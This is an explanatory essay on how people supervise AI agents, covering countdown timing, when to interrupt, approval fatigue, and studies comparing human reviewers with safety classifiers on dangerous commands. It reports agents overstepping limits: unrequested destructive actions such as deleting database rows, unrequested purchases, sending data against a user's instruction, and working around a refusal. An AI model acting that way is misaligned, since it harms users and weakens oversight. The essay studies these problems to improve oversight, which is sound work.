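Research that Olson reviews found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and stick to one strategy. He also describes a 1995 accident in which the trained crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon about 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending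 among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were off course, and the aircraft later hit a mountain.

### Is there a good moment to step in?

In management by exception, people must also choose when to act. Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot. The group worked through incidents in an imagined system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude just as rush-hour traffic approaches.

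One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would cause a scramble and waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre beforehand would have swamped the controllers with messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft risked steering them into the ones still choosing their own paths. The group also considered a general warning, but it could have said little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, the controllers left the pilots to avoid each other on their own.

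The researchers had set no hard time limit, so slow reactions cannot explain this outcome. Early on, there was too little evidence to justify stepping in, and waiting for more would have left less time to use it. Dekker and Woods doubt that an alarm can solve this problem, because it has to go off at some fixed threshold, which will usually be too early or too late. They would prefer the automation to report when it is having more and more trouble, so that the supervisor can look into the problem before it becomes an emergency. While it is still sorting messages, well before any countdown to deletion, the inbox agent might show that it is unsure whether the school's messages are newsletters.

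This was a discussion among six people about a system that did not exist, and the dilemma may be milder for most software agents. Taking command of rush-hour air traffic without good reason disrupts dozens of flights, whereas needlessly pausing an inbox cleanup takes a few minutes of the owner's time. When a false alarm does so little harm, she can intervene on weak evidence, provided the product lets her pause and resume without losing finished work.

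### A ten-second countdown

Suppose the agent has written a 60-word reply to the school. It displays the text with the message "Sending in 10 seconds" and a cancel button. The owner is working on a spreadsheet in another window. In this invented example, she takes 2 seconds to notice the message and 5 to leave the spreadsheet behind and remember what she asked the agent to do. Reading 60 words at 240 words a minute takes 15 seconds. She needs 3 more to decide and 1 to click:

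2 + 5 + 15 + 3 + 1 = 26 seconds

Reorienting and reading are both part of the understanding stage of the time condition. The sum includes no time for the cancel button to take effect. The email goes out 16 seconds before she would have stopped it.

A shorter message would help, but not enough. If the agent displayed a 12-word summary instead, she could read it in 3 seconds but would still need 14 in total. The other steps alone take 11 seconds, which is more than the countdown allows. Ten seconds would be a generous warning by the standards of the driving studies, but a driver can see most of what she needs to know by glancing at the road, which isn't possible with an email.

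Many drivers in the driving studies braked first and seem to have decided what to do afterwards. A "wait" button could make a short countdown more useful in the same way. The owner would notice the message, click within a few seconds and then read for as long as she likes. This would turn the countdown into a checkpoint for anyone who responds to it, but it wouldn't protect people who are out of the room.

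It might seem reasonable to extend the countdown to 26 seconds, the time this owner needs. But if 26 seconds is the average, many people will need longer. The nearest measurement of how much people vary comes from a driving study cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was thus 47% of the average. If we assume that email users vary in the same proportion, and that their times follow a lognormal curve, in which most people are fairly close together and a few take much longer, we can calculate how many would cancel in time:

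| Length of countdown | Share of present users who could cancel in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3% |
| 26 seconds | 59% |
| 30 seconds | 71% |
| 45 seconds | 93% |
| 60 seconds | 98% |

If a countdown lasted only as long as users need on average, about four in ten would be too late. To include 99% of users, it would have to last about 67 seconds, more than two and a half times the average. These figures are illustrative and do not predict how any real product would perform. The slow group will probably include people who read slowly, use a screen reader or are working in a second language, so a countdown based on the average would repeatedly fail some of the same people. The slow group would also include fast readers who happened to be on the phone.

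Longer countdowns delay every correct email as well as the wrong ones. People may also use the extra time to put off looking, as drivers did when they were in no hurry. A designer could reserve long countdowns for actions with serious consequences, or start the countdown only when the message is visible on the screen the person is using. Neither would help with an action that has to happen within seconds. For those actions, Bainbridge's advice to rely on an automatic response still seems right.

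None of these driving and cockpit experiments timed people deciding whether to veto an AI agent's action before a deadline. Even the study with the 60-second countdown measured how soon drivers took control of a car, which they were going to do anyway. An email user may decide that no action is needed, and a record of clicks would not distinguish her from someone who never saw the message.

### What carries over to software

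The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over to AI agents than the number of seconds. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about applying their times even to real roads, because nearly all the studies used simulators, but they think the directions may hold. A person supervising an agent will plausibly miss a silent pop-up more easily than one with a sound, respond more slowly the first time she sees a warning, and take longer when her hands are busy, though it is much less plausible that she will need 2.72 seconds.

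Drivers have several advantages over an agent's user. They have had driving lessons, and those in the BMW simulator had also practised responding to the warning before the test. They are already at the controls, and their task is always much the same, since they look at the road and then brake or steer. An agent's user may be in a meeting or asleep when a request arrives, and it could concern a refund, a calendar or a deleted folder. She has to remember which task the request belongs to before she can judge it. Unless the product provides a pause button, she also has no single action as reliably useful as braking.

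Someone supervising an agent may be able to respond faster than a driver, because if her hand is already on the mouse, she can click almost at once. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task back to the wheel than to perceive and process the warning. Most of the supervisor's time goes into understanding the proposed action, which takeover times do not measure separately. Pilots are a closer comparison because they too have to judge whether a proposed action fits a goal. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often judged wrongly despite their training.

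The most useful difference between driving and email is that an email can usually wait. Carmakers have to ask how little warning a driver can manage with, because a car at 120 km/h keeps moving and its sensors have a limited range. An email agent can often be built to hold a message for several minutes, or until its owner comes back.

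## When should an agent interrupt the person?

An agent that can hold an action can also choose when to ask about it. Suppose the inbox agent needs to know whether the school's messages are newsletters while the owner is halfway through a spreadsheet formula. Asking at once lets her correct the agent sooner but makes her drop the formula. Waiting until she has finished disturbs her less, but the agent may do the wrong thing in the meantime. The best time to ask depends on how much the interruption would disrupt her work and how quickly the harm from waiting grows.

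### What an interruption costs

After dealing with an interruption, a person takes time to get back to the original task, a delay called resumption lag. Interruptions can also cause errors. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist to talk to air traffic control and never went back to it. They took off with the wing flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

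Bailey and Konstan (2006) measured more ordinary effects of interruption. They gave people short tasks, such as adding numbers or filling in a registration form, and interrupted them during or between tasks with news headlines or questions about the stock market. Interruptions during a task made people take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious, according to Iqbal and Bailey's (2010) summary in *Oasis*. These are maximums, so the usual effects were presumably smaller. Iqbal and Bailey also cite studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to recover and resume their work. That time may include several other things office workers do before returning to the task, since finding one's place in a formula, for example, rarely takes that long.

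Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, notes that researchers have found both costs and benefits to interruptions, and thinks timing is one reason their findings conflict. McFarlane cites a study in which interruptions improved performance in some settings but reduced it on complex or demanding tasks. People who have delegated routine work to an agent are more likely to be doing demanding work.

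### Waiting for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment between two units of a person's work, when an interruption is less disruptive than in the middle of one. For the owner, it might come when she finishes the formula. Her breakpoints may not happen at the same time as the agent's checkpoints.

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark breakpoints, where one step ended and the next began. They then had 16 people edit documents, summarise video clips and search for publications on the web. An experimenter followed each person's screen from another computer and interrupted with a full-screen news story, for which the participant had to choose a headline. Sometimes the story arrived at a predicted good moment, such as just after the participant corrected a spelling mistake. At other times it arrived at a predicted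 bad moment, such as during the video, or at random. Each participant also did some tasks without interruption.

Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the story came at a bad moment rather than a good one. They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. But timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on resumption lag, which the software recorded only to the nearest second. Compared with random moments, good moments significantly reduced only the feeling of time pressure. The experiment therefore supports avoiding the worst moments more than it supports searching for the best ones. Annoyance still matters for oversight because someone annoyed by an agent's alerts may turn them off.

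In later experiments, Iqbal and Bailey distinguished three sizes of breakpoint. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when she stops editing code to test it, a medium one when she moves to another file in the same project, and a coarse one when she leaves programming to use a media player. They report that holding notifications until a breakpoint reduced resumption lag and frustration, and that coarser breakpoints reduced both further. They found similar results for editing documents, programming, drawing diagrams and editing images.

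In those experiments, the researchers controlled the order of the work, marked the breakpoints beforehand and triggered the notifications by hand. Real users don't follow a set order, so Iqbal and Bailey built Oasis, a program that detects breakpoints from a stream of the user's actions. Other applications can use it to hold a notification until the next fine, medium or coarse breakpoint. An agent might use such a service to ask an urgent question when the user finishes a sentence, and to hold a progress report until she closes the document.

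### When programming assistants speak up

Makers of programming assistants have recently applied the same idea. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), JetBrains Research gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions about code quality. It made 229 suggestions over five days, and the developers accepted them more readily after a commit, when they had just saved a finished set of changes, than in the middle of a task.

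Developers also took less time to interpret well-timed unrequested suggestions (45.4 seconds) than suggestions they had asked for (101.4 seconds). The researchers see this as a sign that the well-timed suggestions fitted what the developers were thinking about. But people may ask for help mainly with harder problems, and those answers would take longer to read, so the difference doesn't measure how much time good timing saves.

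Software has to infer from a person's behaviour when to interrupt, and the signs can be ambiguous. The assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) offers help when the programmer finishes a block of code, runs the program or pastes something in. A pause in typing may only mean that she is thinking, so the assistant waits until she has neither edited the text nor moved the cursor for an extended period. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) instead describes a system that withholds suggestions while the programmer is typing fast, making many corrections or dealing with many errors.

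These coding assistants mostly comment on the code the programmer is working on, so the end of her task is a natural time for their comments. But an agent cleaning up an inbox in the background may need an answer while she is in the middle of another task.

### Four methods of interrupting

McFarlane compared four ways of handling this conflict. An immediate interruption arrives as soon as the system has a message. With a negotiated interruption, the system signals that it has a message, and the person decides when, or whether, to deal with it. With a mediated interruption, another piece of software determines when to deliver the message. Scheduled interruptions arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

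In his experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to survive. The interruptions were puzzles in which the player matched shapes or colours. Each puzzle hid the game, which kept running, so a player who stayed away too long lost diplomats. Every trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles.

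| Method | How the puzzles arrived | Where it did best | Where it did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Each puzzle replaced the game at once | Prompt answers; few puzzles left undone | Accuracy on the puzzles; number of task switches |
| Negotiated | A brief flash, after which the player chose when to switch | Saving diplomats | Prompt answers; puzzles left undone |
| Mediated | Software held puzzles while many diplomats were in the air | Few puzzles left undone; efficient play | Predictability, according to players |
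| Scheduled | The game switched to the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds | Fewest task switches | Saving diplomats; prompt answers; puzzles left undone |

Several of these results are ties. For example, immediate and mediated interruption did about equally well at getting all the puzzles done, and negotiated and scheduled interruption did about equally badly. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general method, except when even a small delay in starting on the interruption is critical, where he recommends immediate interruption.

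Negotiation has a serious weakness for oversight: an owner who can put off the agent's question may never answer it. Negotiation is therefore safe only if the agent does nothing harmful in the meantime. The mediated version avoided this problem by keeping count of the waiting puzzles. It interrupted immediately when the game was quiet and let more puzzles build up when the game was busy, but never more than about six. A later study, *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction*, also found that people resumed their main task significantly faster when software chose the moment to interrupt.

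Of the 36 players, 17 liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last. Players tended to perform best at the game with the method they liked best, although their ratings of their own skill at handling interruptions did not predict how well they did. A product could therefore let users choose among the methods, as long as those who choose negotiation are still protected against irreversible actions.

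The experiment put participants under more pressure than most people who use agents face. A puzzle arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, participants could not pause the game, and the puzzles were unrelated to it. Someone who gets three questions an hour from her agent may not need to negotiate over each one.

### When is it worth waiting?

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research compared the expected cost of disturbing a person with an alert now with the expected cost of her seeing it later. They sometimes measured the cost of the disturbance by asking how many dollars she would pay to avoid it. The system should interrupt when delay would cost more.

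Here is an invented example for the inbox. Interrupting the owner now would cost her 4 minutes, including the time to get back into her spreadsheet. She will reach a breakpoint in ten minutes, when the same question would cost her only 1 minute. If the agent is making a mistake, each minute without correction adds 1 minute of rework. If the chance of a mistake is *p*, then

expected cost of waiting = 1 + 10*p* minutes

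With a 10% chance of a mistake, waiting costs 2 minutes on average, which is better than interrupting now. With a 50% chance it costs 6, so the agent should interrupt. The two options are equal at 30%. The answer also depends heavily on how far away the breakpoint is:

| Chance of a mistake | Interrupt now | Breakpoint in 1 minute | Breakpoint in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 2 minutes |
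| 30% | 4 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

If the breakpoint is a minute away, waiting is better even when the agent is certainly wrong, because waiting would then waste only 2 minutes. The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, which is also important for deciding where to place checkpoints.

In practice, nobody knows exactly when the next breakpoint will come. Bounded deferral deals with this by setting a limit. The system waits for the person to become free, but alerts her anyway if she is still busy when the limit expires. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, give a formula for the expected cost *W* of setting the limit at time *t*:

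*W*(*t*) = [*c* + *f*(*t*)] *g*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) [−*g*′(*s*)] d*s*

Here *c* is the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy, *f*(*t*) is the cost of a delay of length *t*, and *g*(*t*) is the probability that she is still busy after that time. The first part covers the case in which she stays busy until the limit, so the cost includes both the interruption and the whole delay. The second part covers the cases in which she becomes free at an earlier time *s*, so the cost includes only the delay up to then.

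The formula becomes simpler if a busy person is equally likely to become free in any given minute. If we call that rate λ, waiting a little longer reduces the expected cost as long as

*f*′(*t*) < λ*c*

The left side is the time we expect to lose by waiting another minute, and the right side is the time we expect to save. In the inbox example, an interruption takes 3 minutes more now than at a breakpoint, so *c* is 3. If the owner takes ten minutes on average to become free, λ is 0.1 per minute, and waiting is worthwhile when each minute of delay loses less than 0.3 minutes. Each minute of delay loses an average of 0.1 minutes at a 10% chance of a mistake and 0.5 minutes at a 50% chance, so the agent should still wait in the first case and interrupt in the second.

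If each minute of delay does the same harm, the comparison never changes, and the system should either interrupt immediately or wait as long as it takes. Achloptas and Horvitz point out that a limit on waiting makes sense when delay does little harm at first and then suddenly does much more.

### How long do people stay busy?

Busy office workers usually become free soon. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, covers 4,803 busy periods from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees chose the rules for what counted as busy, based on which program they were using and whether someone was talking in their office. The average busy period lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

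Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper limit on how long alerts would wait, since an alert may arrive when a busy period is already partly over. But a randomly timed alert is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one, because long periods take up more of the day. The standard deviation of the durations was 52 seconds, which implies that an alert arriving while someone was busy would wait about 53 seconds on average, slightly longer than the average busy period. That is still a short delay for most email.

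The team also applied bounded deferral to a week of email alerts for two employees. A four-minute limit would have cut the alerts that reached them while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person, a limit of just over one minute was enough for the messages a classifier had marked most urgent. The researchers calculated these figures from logs, so the results do not show whether the employees would have been happy with the delays. The data also come only from people working at their desks, whereas an agent's owner may be in a two-hour meeting.

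### Why an irreversible action changes the calculation

In the inbox example, a mistake gets slowly worse and the owner can always repair it. Suppose instead that the agent will empty the trash in three minutes, that there is a 10% chance the school letters are in it, and that replacing them would take her five hours. If the agent waits ten minutes for a breakpoint, she loses an expected 1 + 0.1 × 300 = 31 minutes, compared with 4 if it interrupts her now. This calculation doesn't work for a loss she could never repair, because it measures harm by the time needed to repair it.

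Bounded deferral can help if the limit leaves the owner enough time to respond before the deletion. In the email example in the previous section, a countdown had to last about 67 seconds to include 99% of the users who were present. If the owner needs as long to judge this deletion, the alert has to appear no later than 1 minute and 53 seconds into the three minutes.

It is much better for the agent to hold the deletion until she answers, because the possible mistake then stops growing and the agent can wait for a convenient time to ask. If it waits for the breakpoint, she loses 1 minute, plus whatever she loses because the cleanup finishes later. Meanwhile, the agent can carry on with steps that do not depend on her answer, such as archiving receipts.

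### Short waits in front of a working agent

Many agent runs take only a minute or two, and users have to decide what to do in the meantime. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow, and staying to read it felt like a waste of time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media. They couldn't plan around the wait because they didn't know whether it would last seconds or an hour.

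The researchers designed Sidecar, a side chat that sits next to the agent's own chat in the browser. It reads the agent's conversation and trace, and lists decisions the agent has made that the user did not specify, along with ideas worth exploring. The user can ask it questions while the agent works. Sidecar cannot change the work, so to act on what it lists, the user must pass an instruction to the main agent.

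Sixteen people then did one task with Sidecar and one without, for about 15 minutes each. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait was just over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. The percentages exclude time spent on a phone or in another program.

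Participants also felt that their attention was less fragmented with Sidecar, with the median rating falling from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. But the median for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. The lower demand without Sidecar isn't necessarily better, since people who are shopping in another tab do little supervision. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and some into working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. Participants found suggestions about steps too far ahead tiring, and one described a loop in which each idea led to another before they had dealt with the first.

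Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one and intervened. In the run without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. These reports are encouraging, but Pu and colleagues did not plant mistakes and count how many the participants caught. Participants also had little at stake, each used Sidecar for only one task, and five said its novelty had helped hold their interest.

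Leaving the tab created a second kind of interruption. Six participants described having to break off their side task when the agent stalled or needed input, and one said of the constant checking, "your vigilance is everywhere". Sidecar reduced the problem by giving people a reason to stay in the tab, which makes sense for a one-minute wait but not a forty-minute one.

### Status, sound or phone?

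A status line on the agent's page disturbs people least, but it reaches only those who are looking at the page. Even they can miss it. One person whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often didn't notice that a run had finished, despite watching for it. An early version of Sidecar displayed cards that appeared and disappeared during waits. These drew too much attention, so the team switched to a permanent box in which only the text changes.

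Desktop notifications can reach someone who is using another program, but people often don't act on them. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that about a quarter of email notifications led people to switch to their email immediately. Users mainly wanted to know what had arrived. When participants turned notifications off for a week as part of the study, some checked their email more often and others less. An agent that sends no alerts may therefore lead some users to keep checking on it and others to forget about it. A response rate of one in four is fine for routine email but would be dangerous if the agent were about to do something irreversible.

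Sound probably gets a faster response, as it did in the driving studies. The evidence about phones is older and less direct. McFarlane cites a 1992 experiment in which on-screen messages disrupted people entering data more than phone calls or visitors did, possibly because the messages appeared on the same screen as the work. But we can infer little about today's phone notifications from phone calls in 1992.

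None of these studies compares the three channels for people supervising AI agents. Older guidelines for Navy command systems, which McFarlane also cites, recommend matching the strength of an alert to its importance and letting the user decide when to respond. Adamczyk and Bailey similarly suggest choosing the weakest signal that will get the person's attention in time. For the inbox agent, that could mean a status line for finished archiving, a desktop notification for a question that can wait, and a sound or phone notification only if delay would cause harm. Using the strongest signals sparingly may also slow the decline in attention that comes with repeated prompts.

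### Supervising several agents

Interruptions that are tolerable from one agent can become unmanageable from several. Suppose a person runs eight agents and each asks her a question every 20 minutes, which makes 24 questions an hour. If each interruption takes up 4 minutes of her time, an hour's questions would take 96 minutes. If the agents wait for breakpoints and each question takes up 1 minute, they would take 24 minutes. That is still two-fifths of her working time, so she might do better with fewer agents.

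A countdown that is long enough for one agent can be too short when several run at once. If three agents start 30-second countdowns together and the person needs 14 seconds to review each action, she finishes the second review at 28 seconds and the third at 42, after that agent has already acted.

There is little direct evidence on how people manage several agents at once. Four participants in the Sidecar experiment said they run several coding agents at the same time, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track of them. Two participants sometimes give the same prompt to several agents and check on each. Pu and colleagues suggest that a future version of Sidecar could oversee all the agents and highlight those that most need attention, or encourage the user to focus on one or two.

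McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to keep track of the hidden game while they solved a puzzle, and could resume it almost at once. Others lost track of it completely and had to start again from what they saw on the screen. Some also felt obliged to finish every waiting puzzle once they had seen the first, even as diplomats fell out of sight. He offers these as untested observations, but a person working through a queue of questions from one agent could neglect another agent in the same way.

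A mediator could sort the questions from all eight agents, deliver the urgent ones and group the rest for her next breakpoint. But McFarlane cites a warning that whoever delegates interruptions to a mediator must then supervise it. If the mediator wrongly holds back the question about the school letters, she will not know it was asked, so the deletion must stay on hold until she answers.

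## Do people examine the actions they are asked to approve?

If an agent waits for the inbox owner's approval before deleting her emails, she can take as long as she likes to answer, but she may still click "allow" without reading the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

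The 97% approval rate for commands does not prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret, because people may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence that many would rather not review commands at all. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had written one broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

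### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Usage records cannot show how many dangerous actions people catch, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

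The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. This result gives little reason to expect people to catch what software misses, although these testers were reading every prompt and might have done better with only a few.

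The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. One likely reason is that they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose in a test environment. A developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts sooner, some of the decline would also reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

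Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative that did better in the experiment, and promotes it by reporting that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Besides the 89%, a buyer needs to know how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic does not report that number for this experiment.

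### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

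These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show which mode is safer overall. For example, if the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and no harm occurred in the rest, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode. Auto mode would then have the higher rate. These flagging rates are invented, but the real ones would be needed to rule out this reversal. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

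The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands. It is good evidence that people who approve a long series of commands in somebody else's project catch few dangerous ones. The exact rate at which people catch dangerous commands when supervising their own work is unknown.

### Why attention runs out

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A 2018 study by Anthony Vance and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to examine how people become habituated to security warnings. Habits can also carry over from one product to another. In a 2010 field experiment cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people tended to accept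 consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. A new user of an agent may therefore already have years of practice at clicking "OK", which could help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much from the start.

The problem gets worse when few of the actions need to be stopped. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005, in a laboratory task resembling baggage screening, that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. After finding nothing in hundreds of images, people stop searching sooner and are more willing to say that nothing is there. The owner of the inbox is in a similar position if the first 300 emails she checks before deletion are all junk.

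False alarms reduce the response in a different way, because people learn that the signal is usually wrong. An approval prompt for a harmless action works much like a false alarm, since it takes attention that turns out not to be needed. Ignoring such prompts can even be reasonable, given the time it takes to read them. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes 15 seconds to read, a person would spend over four hours reading prompts for every dangerous action.

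### What a filter does to the odds

Removing most of the harmless prompts should help with all of these effects. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter forwards 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the safe ones to a person, and lets the rest run:

dangerous actions forwarded = 0.90 × 10 = 9

safe actions forwarded = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

The person now sees about 209 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 1 in 23 is for a dangerous action, up from 1 in 1,000. One dangerous action runs without any warning.

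How much this helps depends on what the person does with the 209 prompts. The catch rates in this table are assumptions:

| Arrangement | Prompts to read | Dangerous actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tired person reviews everything, catching 5% | 10,000 | 0.5 of 10 |
| Filter forwards, person catches 15% | 209 | 1.4 of 10 |
| Filter forwards, person catches 60% | 209 | 5.4 of 10 |
| Filter blocks whatever it flags | 0 | 9 of 10 |
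| Very careful person reviews everything, catching 95% | 10,000 | 9.5 of 10 |

A filter is nearly useless if the person who receives its warnings approves the flagged actions anyway. Blocking those actions instead stops far more of the dangerous ones, but also blocks about 200 safe ones. The approach in the last row is the safest, but hardly anyone could keep it up for 10,000 prompts.

Giving people fewer prompts may not make them better at catching actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, a model let 8 harmless actions run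 and passed on the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the second blocked 53.9%, even though such actions made up a much higher share of the requests the second group saw. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could not show much relief from fatigue.

Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, and their answers clearly varied with the content. Of those who reviewed all 18 actions, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since people can welcome help they didn't ask for. Yan's participants blocked a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap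 to the plain descriptions alone.

### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests, and another complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

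People are probably less careful than they report. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of 16 agent users. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

Practitioners do examine some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, three-quarters said they check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read than write, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator access. Interviewees also cared about whether an action fitted the task and whether they could undo it. A prompt could help by stating whether and how the user can undo the action.

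The interviews also suggest caution about using people's past approvals to predict what they will allow next, as some products and research systems do. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. An agent that learns from a tired user's approvals could treat actions the user approved without paying attention as allowed from then on.

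A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving people separate options for refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, if the owner of the inbox won't let the agent delete the school's messages, she presumably doesn't want it to mark them as spam either.

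### Prompts that contain the evidence

Even an attentive person can't make a good decision if the approval prompt leaves out information they need. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

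Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four prompt designs. The simplest briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Participants still had to judge whether this was allowed. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

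| Prompt design | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Instructions and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

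Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the extra benefit of organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth design lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The time saving over the log was somewhat clearer. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

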